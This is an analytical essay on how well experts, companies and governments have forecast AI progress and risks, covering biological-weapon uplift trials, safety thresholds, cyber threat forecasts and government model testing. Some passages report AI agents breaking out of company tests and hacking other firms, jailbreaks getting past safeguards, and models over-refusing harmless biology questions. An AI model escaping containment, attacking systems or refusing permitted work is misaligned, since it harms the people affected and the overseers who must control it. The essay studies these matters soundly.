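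Cotra's model was also easier to correct than a survey date of 2060, which doesn't show what would have to change for it to be wrong. Anyone following the model's inputs could see that algorithms were improving much faster than expected and move the date earlier, as Hobbhahn did within about two years.

It was much less useful to anyone who took only the date from it. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* alleges that Open Philanthropy's long timelines, which centred on Cotra's estimate, steered its funding and crowded out better-founded views. The post invites readers to dispute this claim, which has not been established. If it is right, one badly researched estimate may have influenced where a major funder put its money for years.

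"AI 2027" has been useful in a different way, as a timeline to compare events against. In February 2026 its authors calculated what would follow if events continued at 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's takeoff begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. Dividing both by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around the end of 2030 and Lifland's was 2035. Nine months later both had moved to dates near or before the start of that range, so the simple calculation was a better guide to their later forecasts than their more elaborate model was. This is only one case, and the new dates may also be wrong.

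The group's judgment may be better than its models. Three of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the AI Digest survey for 2025, according to the AI Futures Project. But those forecasts covered only one year, and two of the three had their worst result on a question where they overestimated progress in AI research.

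## Judgments about AI help with biological weapons

Most forecasts of AGI can't be tested for years, but researchers can already run experiments on the danger that a chatbot will help people with little training make a biological weapon. Between 2024 and 2026, a think tank, two AI companies, several panels of forecasters and a team of laboratory scientists judged this danger. Some concluded that AI added no risk and others thought it could multiply the risk by five, but they were mostly answering different questions.

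### Planning exercises in early 2024

RAND published one of the earliest tests in January 2024 (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). Teams of researchers played attackers and planned a biological attack. According to a critique by Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, RAND used 15 teams of three people and four scenarios, and every team could use the internet. In each scenario, two teams also had a chatbot, each a different one. The teams with chatbots did not produce significantly more workable plans.

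The RAND researchers concluded that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state group. Walsh replies that this may be an overstatement, since the exercise tested only planning. The exercise also had only one team per chatbot in each scenario, so a single very able or very careless team could hide a real effect or create a false one.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial from the same month, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. A randomly chosen half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Everyone wrote answers to five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Outside specialists marked the answers without knowing who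 had used GPT-4.

On a ten-point scale, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant, and with 100 people the trial could have detected only very large effects. OpenAI gave just the biologists a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, so their larger gain doesn't show that experts benefit more from AI. Some of the gain in completeness may also reflect length, since chatbots write down every detail and people searching the web often don't.

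OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive, and pointed out that information alone is not enough to make a weapon. This was a better conclusion than RAND's, which rested on similar evidence, because a small trial that detects no effect does not rule one out. RAND soon posted a more worried commentary from *Nature* on its website, *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024). The commentary reported that Los Alamos National Laboratory had begun testing whether the newer GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks.

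### A test result expected after 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of how capable AI would have to become before the risk of a human-caused epidemic grew. In the study, 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%.

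Participants then made conditional forecasts for 13 scenarios about what AI could do. In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test on troubleshooting experiments. Under that scenario, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, only months after the survey. This error is even larger than most of those in the 2022 tournament's benchmark forecasts, and the experts made it in their own field.

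Read literally, the study implies that the annual risk was five times as high once o3 had passed the mark. A later survey casts doubt on this. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and superforecasters about a human-caused outbreak in 2028, using a slightly broader definition. AI had already met the condition when they were asked, yet their median was again 0.3%. Perhaps many of them didn't know about o3's result, or thought that companies' new safeguards had cancelled it out. They were also different people from the earlier respondents. But experts who imagine a striking future ability may overestimate how much it will worry them when it arrives. If so, conditional forecasts of this kind deserve less weight.

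Events are unlikely to show which figure is right, because even at 1.5% a year it would take about 46 years to reach an even chance of one such epidemic. Individual forecasts also differed far more than the two medians do. In the later survey, a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more.

The experts in the 2025 study did think precautions would reduce the risk. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI allowed half of non-experts to make influenza virus. This estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

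### What Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic had to decide which safeguards to apply before anyone had run a large laboratory trial. Its policy set a capability threshold for models that could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained in May 2025 that the policy required stronger safeguards unless the company had established that a model was well below this threshold.

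Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. It had not concluded that the model had crossed it. Anthropic had judged an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the threshold not to need these safeguards. Opus 4 did much better on several written tasks related to biological weapons, and some outside testers reported that it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, had improved less and did not get the stronger safeguards.

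The main safeguard was a set of separate AI models that scanned conversations in real time and blocked a narrow range of material about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks and tightened security against theft of the model. It said it might remove these measures if further testing showed they were unnecessary.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a computer. It treated the system as "High" risk in biology. Forecasters in the AI Digest survey had put the chance of that rating at 30%. OpenAI too called the rating a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

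### Eight weeks in a laboratory

By then, a trial that came much closer to testing the companies' fear was under way. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience access to a real laboratory in Massachusetts. The participants, most of them undergraduates, could attend 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August 2025. Earlier public experiments of this kind had at most ten participants or lasted only a short time.

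The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biology. All participants first had four hours of training in using AI. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from, and the researchers had registered their main measure in advance.

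Participants worked alone on five tasks that use the same kinds of skill as building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out what to do and which supplies to request. The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

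| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring a quantity of RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, five without AI and four with it, so AI made no detectable difference to the main result. The largest gap was in growing cells, where the group with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average. That gap narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants (p = 0.059) and reached it among the 128 who attended nearly every session (p = 0.025). Because the study compared several tasks, one result like this could easily be due to chance.

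The researchers also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, AI probably helped people get started and get further.

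Several observations suggest why AI didn't help more. The models often gave wrong answers on the DNA task, and novices may have been unable to spot the errors. Participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Handling cells without contaminating them is presumably easier to learn from a video than from text. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI became less confident in it, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

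The main weakness is the small number of successes. The confidence interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The researchers calculated that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### Nearly everybody expected more from AI

When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. Parry and colleagues collected independent forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before anyone knew the results.

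| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest on both success rates, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Still, the order was reversed on the 2022 tournament's AI questions, where domain experts did better than superforecasters. The virologists may have done worst here because they had forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner.

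The virologists did better at predicting the relative effect of AI, though. They expected it to raise the success rate by only a third, which is closer to the result than the superforecasters' doubling, but they overestimated how well beginners would do with or without AI. Because so few people finished, the trial does not rule out even a doubling. It does contradict the forecasts of the success rate with AI. Four of 77 people succeeded, so the true rate was probably between 2% and 13%, below both the overall forecast of 27% and the superforecasters' 16%.

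METR's trial with programmers surprised people in the same way. In both biology and software, people have tended to underestimate how well AI does on written tests and overestimate how much it helps someone do real work.

After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. On the risk of an outbreak in 2028, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small revision was reasonable, since the trial covered one group of possible attackers and used models that were already ageing. The forecasters also expected a repeat of the trial in 2026 to find a success rate of 7% with AI, rising to 11% by 2030. Half of their 2026 forecasts were between 6% and 7.5%. They had seen one another's estimates by then, which may explain why they agreed so closely about something so uncertain.

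There seems to be no published repeat with 2026 models yet. Anthropic ran two further uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. One trial concerned a virology protocol and the other a catastrophic biological scenario, so both were probably written exercises.

### A test, a laboratory task and an attack

These findings do not contradict each other. The Virology Capabilities Test measures what a model knows when an expert has written the question. In the laboratory, a beginner had to notice that something was wrong, describe it, judge whether the model's answer made sense and carry it out by hand. Any of these steps can fail, however good the model is. When other researchers gave novices written and computer-based biology problems, those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. The models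 often did better still on their own, so the novices were not making full use of them.

The laboratory trial also involved planning, because participants had to find their own methods. If better plans had been enough, the AI group should have finished more often. The results suggest that the laboratory work was the harder obstacle for beginners in 2025.

An attack is much harder than the trial, in which the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to combine the steps into a complete project, avoid the police or spread a disease. But real attackers could take longer than eight weeks, work in a group or already be trained. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases from September 2026 in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists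 using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company blocked them. Such research is far less than an attack, but these users were scientists, while the trial studied novices.

The forecasters made a similar distinction. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a future laboratory trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate of outbreak risk rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

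Hong and colleagues gave the best answer on what AI did for beginners in mid-2025, because they measured it. SecureBio's testing was the best guide to the models' knowledge, and experts' forecasts were years behind its results. RAND and OpenAI provided useful early evidence about planning, and OpenAI interpreted it more carefully than RAND did. Nobody has given a well-supported estimate of the chance of an actual attack. The figures of 0.3% and 1.5% are informed opinions, and no one has shown that people can estimate such small probabilities accurately.

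### The thresholds in 2026

Anthropic has since moved from doubt to a firmer judgment about the lower of the two danger thresholds it now uses. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel one. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

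Three weeks later Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concluded that this model was also below CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biology and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. In November Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

The laboratory trial does not refute the CB-1 judgment, because its participants used models more than a year older. But it is a reason to ask how much of the evidence for that judgment comes from written tests, which in 2025 poorly predicted what beginners could do.

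The CB-2 judgment is harder to assess, partly because Anthropic changed the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the policy used to describe help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new wording requires a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, though its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold" for novel weapons among the changes to its policy. The wording matters because Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers without safeguards, which sounds close to what the old wording described.

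Anthropic also called its decision on Mythos 5 a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Doubt about the lower threshold had led the company to strengthen its safeguards in 2025, but in 2026 it did not treat the higher threshold as crossed despite doubt about it. This fits a policy change in February 2026 that put less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card.

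In practice, Anthropic was still cautious. It allowed only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1 and put expanded biological safeguards on its generally available models. But outsiders can check compliance with a rule such as "apply the safeguards unless you can rule the danger out" more easily than they can check an overall judgment.

### Whether caution was a mistake

The laboratory trial included Opus 4 with its biology filters off, and most of the participants had the kind of basic scientific education that Anthropic's threshold describes. The trial was therefore close to a direct test of the fear behind the company's decision in May 2025, and it found no significant help from the models. Someone could reasonably conclude that the safeguards were unnecessary.

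That conclusion would be too strong, because even with 153 people and eight weeks of work, the researchers could not rule out that AI more than doubled a beginner's chance of success. Anthropic's claim that it could not rule out the danger was still true after the trial. A precaution can also be right even if the danger turns out to be small.

Whether it was right depends on the safeguards' drawbacks and on what they might prevent. The experts' conditional forecasts allow a rough calculation. They thought that if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, safeguards and DNA screening together would cut the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. With at least 100,000 deaths in each epidemic, that would save at least 850 lives a year on average. If there was only a 5% chance that a model was that capable, the expected saving would still be more than 40 lives a year, though some of that would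 come from the screening. These estimates rest on opinions, and using the lowest forecasts would give a figure close to zero.

Anthropic was right to apply the safeguards, given what it knew in May 2025. It expected them to add moderate computing costs and wrongly block a few conversations. It could also reverse the decision, whereas nobody can recall a stolen model or undo an epidemic. The safeguards would do fairly well whether or not the danger was real, which meets Lempert and his colleagues' criterion for a robust strategy under deep uncertainty.

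The same rule is harder to defend when the safeguards block a lot of useful work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because too many harmless requests were triggering them. It still blocked work in areas such as virology and toxicology that could be used for good or harm.

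SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) suggests that the problem continued. SecureBio regularly asks models from ten developers a set of 542 biology questions, some hazardous and some harmless. In October one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the harmless ones, though this rose to 57% in early November. Some of these questions are close to being hazardous, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. But refusing to help biologists with vaccines or diagnostic tests also does harm, and it might cause more than 40 deaths a year.

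Nobody can prove that a model is harmless, so a company that keeps its safeguards until it can "rule out" danger will keep them forever, or quietly change the standard when they become inconvenient. It would be better to say in advance what evidence would be enough to relax them. For example, a company could agree to do so if a laboratory trial ruled out a doubling of beginners' success rate. If success were as rare as it was in 2025, such a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. They published six months after their last session, and by then the companies had released newer models.

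## Government risk assessments

To judge AI risk, governments have intelligence analysts forecast how attackers will use AI, ask scientists to summarise the evidence, and test models at state institutes, sometimes before release. Officials therefore see material that most forecasters cannot, but they seldom publish numerical forecasts that anyone can score.

### "At least decades"

In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by a committee that coordinated technology policy across the US government. The committee agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy.

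If "at least decades" means 20 years or more, nobody can confirm the judgment before 2036. It would be wrong if general AI arrived sooner, as several of the forecasters described earlier now expect.

The committee also did not report how unsure experts were. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts that same year gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task within nine years. Those results came out in 2017, too late for the committee to quote. But it could have asked its own experts how likely they were to be wrong, and an answer of one in ten might have changed its policy advice.

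### Putting probabilities into words

Intelligence analysts have struggled for decades with phrases like this. In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant about a 65% chance. When he asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, though they had all approved the same sentence.

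British analysts now use a fixed scale, which the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out.

| Phrase | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

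According to the guidance, analysts prefer words because most of their judgments aren't based on quantitative data, so "55%" would look too precise. But each word covers a range of probabilities, which makes the forecasts hard to score. If a "likely" event happens, an analyst who meant 55% gets a Brier score of 0.20 and one who meant 75% gets 0.06.

Readers may also not know the scale. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski reports on a quiz that asked people to put numbers on such phrases. Answers varied most for "realistic possibility".

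The guidance keeps probability separate from confidence, which describes how sound the evidence is. An analyst can have high confidence that an event has only a 10% chance. Even specialists can confuse the two. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) reported a British judgment of "almost certainly" as "95-100% confidence", although the analysts had given no confidence rating.

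### Forecasts of AI-assisted hacking

That judgment came from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency responsible for computer security. Its analysts combine classified intelligence with academic, industry and public information. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covered the next two years, and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, extended the forecast. The table lists the main judgments from both reports.

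| Date | Judgment | Likelihood | Events to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AI increases the volume and impact of attacks | almost certain | attacks rose, but AI's share is unknown |
| 2024 | AI helps ransomware gangs break into systems | likely | plausible, but nobody has measured it |
| 2024 | Only groups with expertise, money and good training data make sophisticated use of AI | highly likely | partly right |
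| 2024 | More advanced uses appear before 2025 | unlikely | none publicly known |
| 2025 | Finding and exploiting software flaws is the most important use | highly likely | looks right |
| 2025 | More states and criminals gain AI hacking tools | highly likely | looks right |
| 2025 | Critical systems become more vulnerable if defences lag | realistic possibility | too vague to grade |
| 2025 | Everyone has AI for defence by 2027 | remote chance | has not happened |
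| 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | unlikely | disputed |

The first judgment sounds right but is hard to check. In 2024 the NCSC wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively. It handled 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. But attacks can increase for many other reasons, and there is no count of how many would have failed without AI.

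Many of the other judgments were very easy to get right. Five of the six key judgments from 2025 contain the words "almost certainly", including one that poor security would give attackers more opportunity to misuse AI. A forecaster who assigns a 97% probability to such claims will get an almost perfect Brier score without any special knowledge of AI.

The NCSC took more of a risk by naming software flaws as the area to watch, and the evidence has supported it. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report that in 2025 the best models' success rate at reproducing a set of real vulnerabilities on the first attempt rose from under 10% to almost 30%. By May 2026, cybersecurity companies were also reporting large advances in using AI to find flaws.

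Its judgment on automation was probably its least successful. Attackers came close to full automation in 2025, when the Chinese state-sponsored group described earlier used Anthropic's model for most of a hacking campaign, though people still made some of the key decisions. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, AI agents broke out of company tests and hacked into other firms with no human attacker involved.

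The NCSC's assessment stated without qualification that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", and a reader who planned around that would have been wrong about the technology. The sentence before it is easier to defend, because something with a 25% to 35% chance can happen without the estimate being bad. One could also argue that these break-ins don't count, since the NCSC was writing about states and criminals.

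How good the NCSC's record looks depends largely on how this one judgment is scored. Five of the judgments in the table are clear enough to score roughly: advanced uses before 2025, software flaws, wider access to tools, universal defence and automation. Using the midpoint of each range, their average Brier score is 0.045 if the break-ins don't count as fully automated attacks and 0.125 if they do. Either score would be respectable if the questions were hard, but several were easy.

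The forecasts have proved more accurate than the reasoning behind them. In 2024 the NCSC expected sophisticated attackers to need their own high-quality data, perhaps a large collection of malware, to train a specialised model, but the Chinese group used a commercial model. The NCSC had mentioned a realistic possibility that data and expertise would matter less as better models spread, but in 2025 it again emphasised training data. The 2025 document also warned that "technical surprise is likely", which was one of the NCSC's better judgments.

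### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 commissioned the International AI Safety Report to get a shared account of the science. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chairs it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Fox and colleagues, 2025), in January 2025.

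A team of more than 30 people wrote the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists read early drafts. The writers then sent a combined draft to senior scientists, companies, civil society groups and a panel nominated by governments and international bodies. The writers considered all the comments but had the final say on the text. By contrast, governments approve the UN climate panel's summary line by line.

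Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reviewed the text, which gave them a chance to correct it but also to soften it. The contributors disagree on important questions. The writers include Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to spread slowly like earlier technologies, and Tom Davidson, whose version of Cotra's model gives much earlier dates for advanced AI than most researchers do.

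Perhaps for this reason, the report often describes disagreements without settling them. In 2025 Bengio and his colleagues wrote that AI could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and that the evidence supported each possibility. They reported that some experts found it implausible that AI would escape human control within several years, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm would be so great.

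The 2026 edition presents four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In these scenarios, AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. All four are described as "plausible", and almost any outcome would fit one of them. The 2026 edition also describes events since 2025 as largely consistent with the "rapid AI progress trajectories" in the first edition, which had covered slow and extremely rapid progress too.

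This is still better than the confident consensus of the 2009 and 2016 academic panels. If experts cannot agree on the odds, officials should prepare for several scenarios, as the 2026 edition recommends. But an official with a limited budget also needs to know whether most experts think acceleration is likely or only possible.

The second edition goes some way towards this by including forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. In a pilot study, forecasters specialising in AI gave a median 20% chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years to 2024. Superforecasters gave 8%. Such forecasts are useful because they can be proved wrong. The edition also quotes the expert panel's FrontierMath forecast for 2030, which AI systems passed within months.

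### How quickly the report went out of date

Writing on the first edition of the International AI Safety Report ended on 5 December 2024. Fifteen days later OpenAI announced o3, which did much better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests. Bengio had to add a note before publication saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning, one that he and many other experts had thought was out of reach until recently.

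A yearly report was evidently too slow, so the team began publishing shorter updates. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), came out in October 2025. Bengio, Busch and colleagues (2025) followed it in November with an update on safeguards and risk management. The October update was still slightly out of date, as it put the best models' score on SWE-bench Verified at "over 60%" when a company had already reported 74.5%.

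The 2026 edition used evidence published before December 2025 and appeared in February. It lists five things that most experts agreed AI could not do, and events have overtaken two of them:

- **Solve mathematical and scientific problems that need new insight.** An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture in May 2026, three months after publication. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alpöge and Claude followed in the autumn.
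- **Carry out projects lasting several days without help.** By November, METR's tests showed that the best models could finish software tasks that take a person about a working week.

The other three concern household robots, false statements, and languages with little text online. They seem to have held up better.

Some statements were already out of date when the edition was published. It put the best systems' 50% time horizon at just over two hours, but by January the longest was about five hours. It also calculated that, if the trend held, AI would complete tasks of several hours at an 80% success rate by 2027. In May 2026, METR measured an 80% horizon of more than three hours.

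These errors all understate what AI can do, and the way the report is produced makes that almost inevitable. Reviewers need time to read a long draft, and the studies it cites describe models that were current months earlier. When the technology improves every few weeks, careful checking makes the report less accurate about current models. The report is a good guide to how researchers reason about a risk and what evidence they lack, but it is unreliable on what the newest models can do.

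### What government testers found

Governments can avoid part of this delay by testing models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced models since November 2023 and summarised the results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The report describes models that could complete half of AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete tasks that usually require ten years of experience.

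AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months, which it called an upper bound. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which means the length grows almost sixfold in a year instead of almost threefold. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded even the faster trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

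Outside evidence supports the faster estimate. AISI calculated from METR's results that the doubling time for software tasks had been 4.2 months since late 2024. METR uses different tasks, though it tests many of the same models. METR's later figure of 3.6 months makes it more likely that progress had sped up again and that the two models were not a brief exception.

The direction of the trend is more certain than the exact figures. AISI timed human experts on only just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks took people eight hours or more, and the newest models completed nearly all of them. To compare models fairly, AISI also limited how much text a model could process on each task, which made the models look weaker than they were.

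AISI separately had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. This is strong evidence that AI could carry out a long attack without human help, a year after the NCSC had called fully automated attacks unlikely. It is much weaker evidence that AI could successfully attack a well-defended bank, because the models started inside the network and nobody was defending it.

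AISI found that people without scientific training had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for producing a virus if they used AI as well as the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Their probability of success rose by a smaller factor than 4.7. If 20% of people succeeded without AI, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54% succeeded with it.

SecureBio's finding that o3 outperformed most expert virologists on a written test is consistent with this result. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues does not contradict that finding, but it limits what one can conclude from it. Beginners in the trial who used AI had only about 1.6 times the odds of producing a harmless virus in the lab compared with those who did not, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

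### Secrecy and politics

AISI's main advantage over outside researchers is that it can test models before their public release. But outsiders have to take much of what it finds on trust, because it withholds the details of its most dangerous tests to prevent misuse. In February it estimated how fast models were improving at hacking, but it did not publish the estimate until May, so for about three months the public figure greatly understated the pace.

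The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones in September 2025. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models. Researchers at Cisco had already found that an earlier DeepSeek model failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts, so the weakness was probably real.

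The Trump administration had asked for evaluations of Chinese models, including whether they repeated Communist Party views. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented CAISI's results as proof that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Even an accurate measurement can mislead if the government chooses which companies to embarrass. The comparison did little to show how dangerous the American models were.

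Politics also affects the institutions. In 2025 the United States and Britain both removed "safety" from the names of their AI Safety Institutes, and the British government turned its institute's attention more towards security and crime. The United States had a representative on the panel for the first International AI Safety Report but isn't listed for the second, though China still is. These changes suggest that officials influence which questions get an answer, but don't prove that they changed a finding.

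In 2026 American officials began to act on assessments that the public could not see. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, report that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government wanted time to assess it. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models over hacking fears. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but decided not to publish it. Outsiders cannot tell what counts as failing, or whether the government's tests would have caught the agents that broke out that summer.

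## AI companies' assessments of their own models

Research teams at AI companies measure what a model can do and sometimes forecast what the next one will do, while the companies' leaders tell interviewers and governments where AI as a whole will be in a few years. News stories often attribute both kinds of claim to "OpenAI" or "Anthropic", but the two records should be judged separately because careful researchers may work for a chief executive who predicts badly.

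### Predicting GPT-4 from smaller models

One of the best-documented forecasts by a company team concerns GPT-4. OpenAI could not afford to train so large a model several times and adjust it by trial and error, so its researchers wanted to know in advance how the run would turn out. In *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), they describe predicting the model's "loss", a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. They trained much smaller models by the same method and fitted a curve to the results:

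*L*(*C*) = *aCᵇ* + *c*

*C* is the amount of computation, *b* is a negative number, and *c* is a floor that the loss cannot get below, however much computation is used. Every tenfold increase in computation therefore removes the same fraction of the loss above the floor. If a small model's loss is 1.00 above the floor and that fraction is a fifth, four tenfold increases reduce the excess to 0.80, 0.64, 0.51 and then 0.41. Researchers can therefore estimate the loss of a model trained with 10,000 times as much computation without training it.

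OpenAI made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from the run itself, and the prediction was very accurate.

Nobody can tell from a model's loss whether it will be able to hack a bank. OpenAI wrote that it could reliably predict only "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces part of the difficulty to multiple-choice tests, where the score also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong answers. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 30% and each of three wrong answers about 23% gets the question right. If one wrong answer rises to 40%, the model gets the question wrong, although the probability of the right answer hasn't changed.

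OpenAI published its forecast of GPT-4's loss in March 2023, after the forecast had proved correct. A company whose forecast had failed would have had little reason to mention it. The GPT-4 result is therefore good evidence that researchers can predict loss, but not that companies' internal forecasts are usually right.

### Holding back GPT-2

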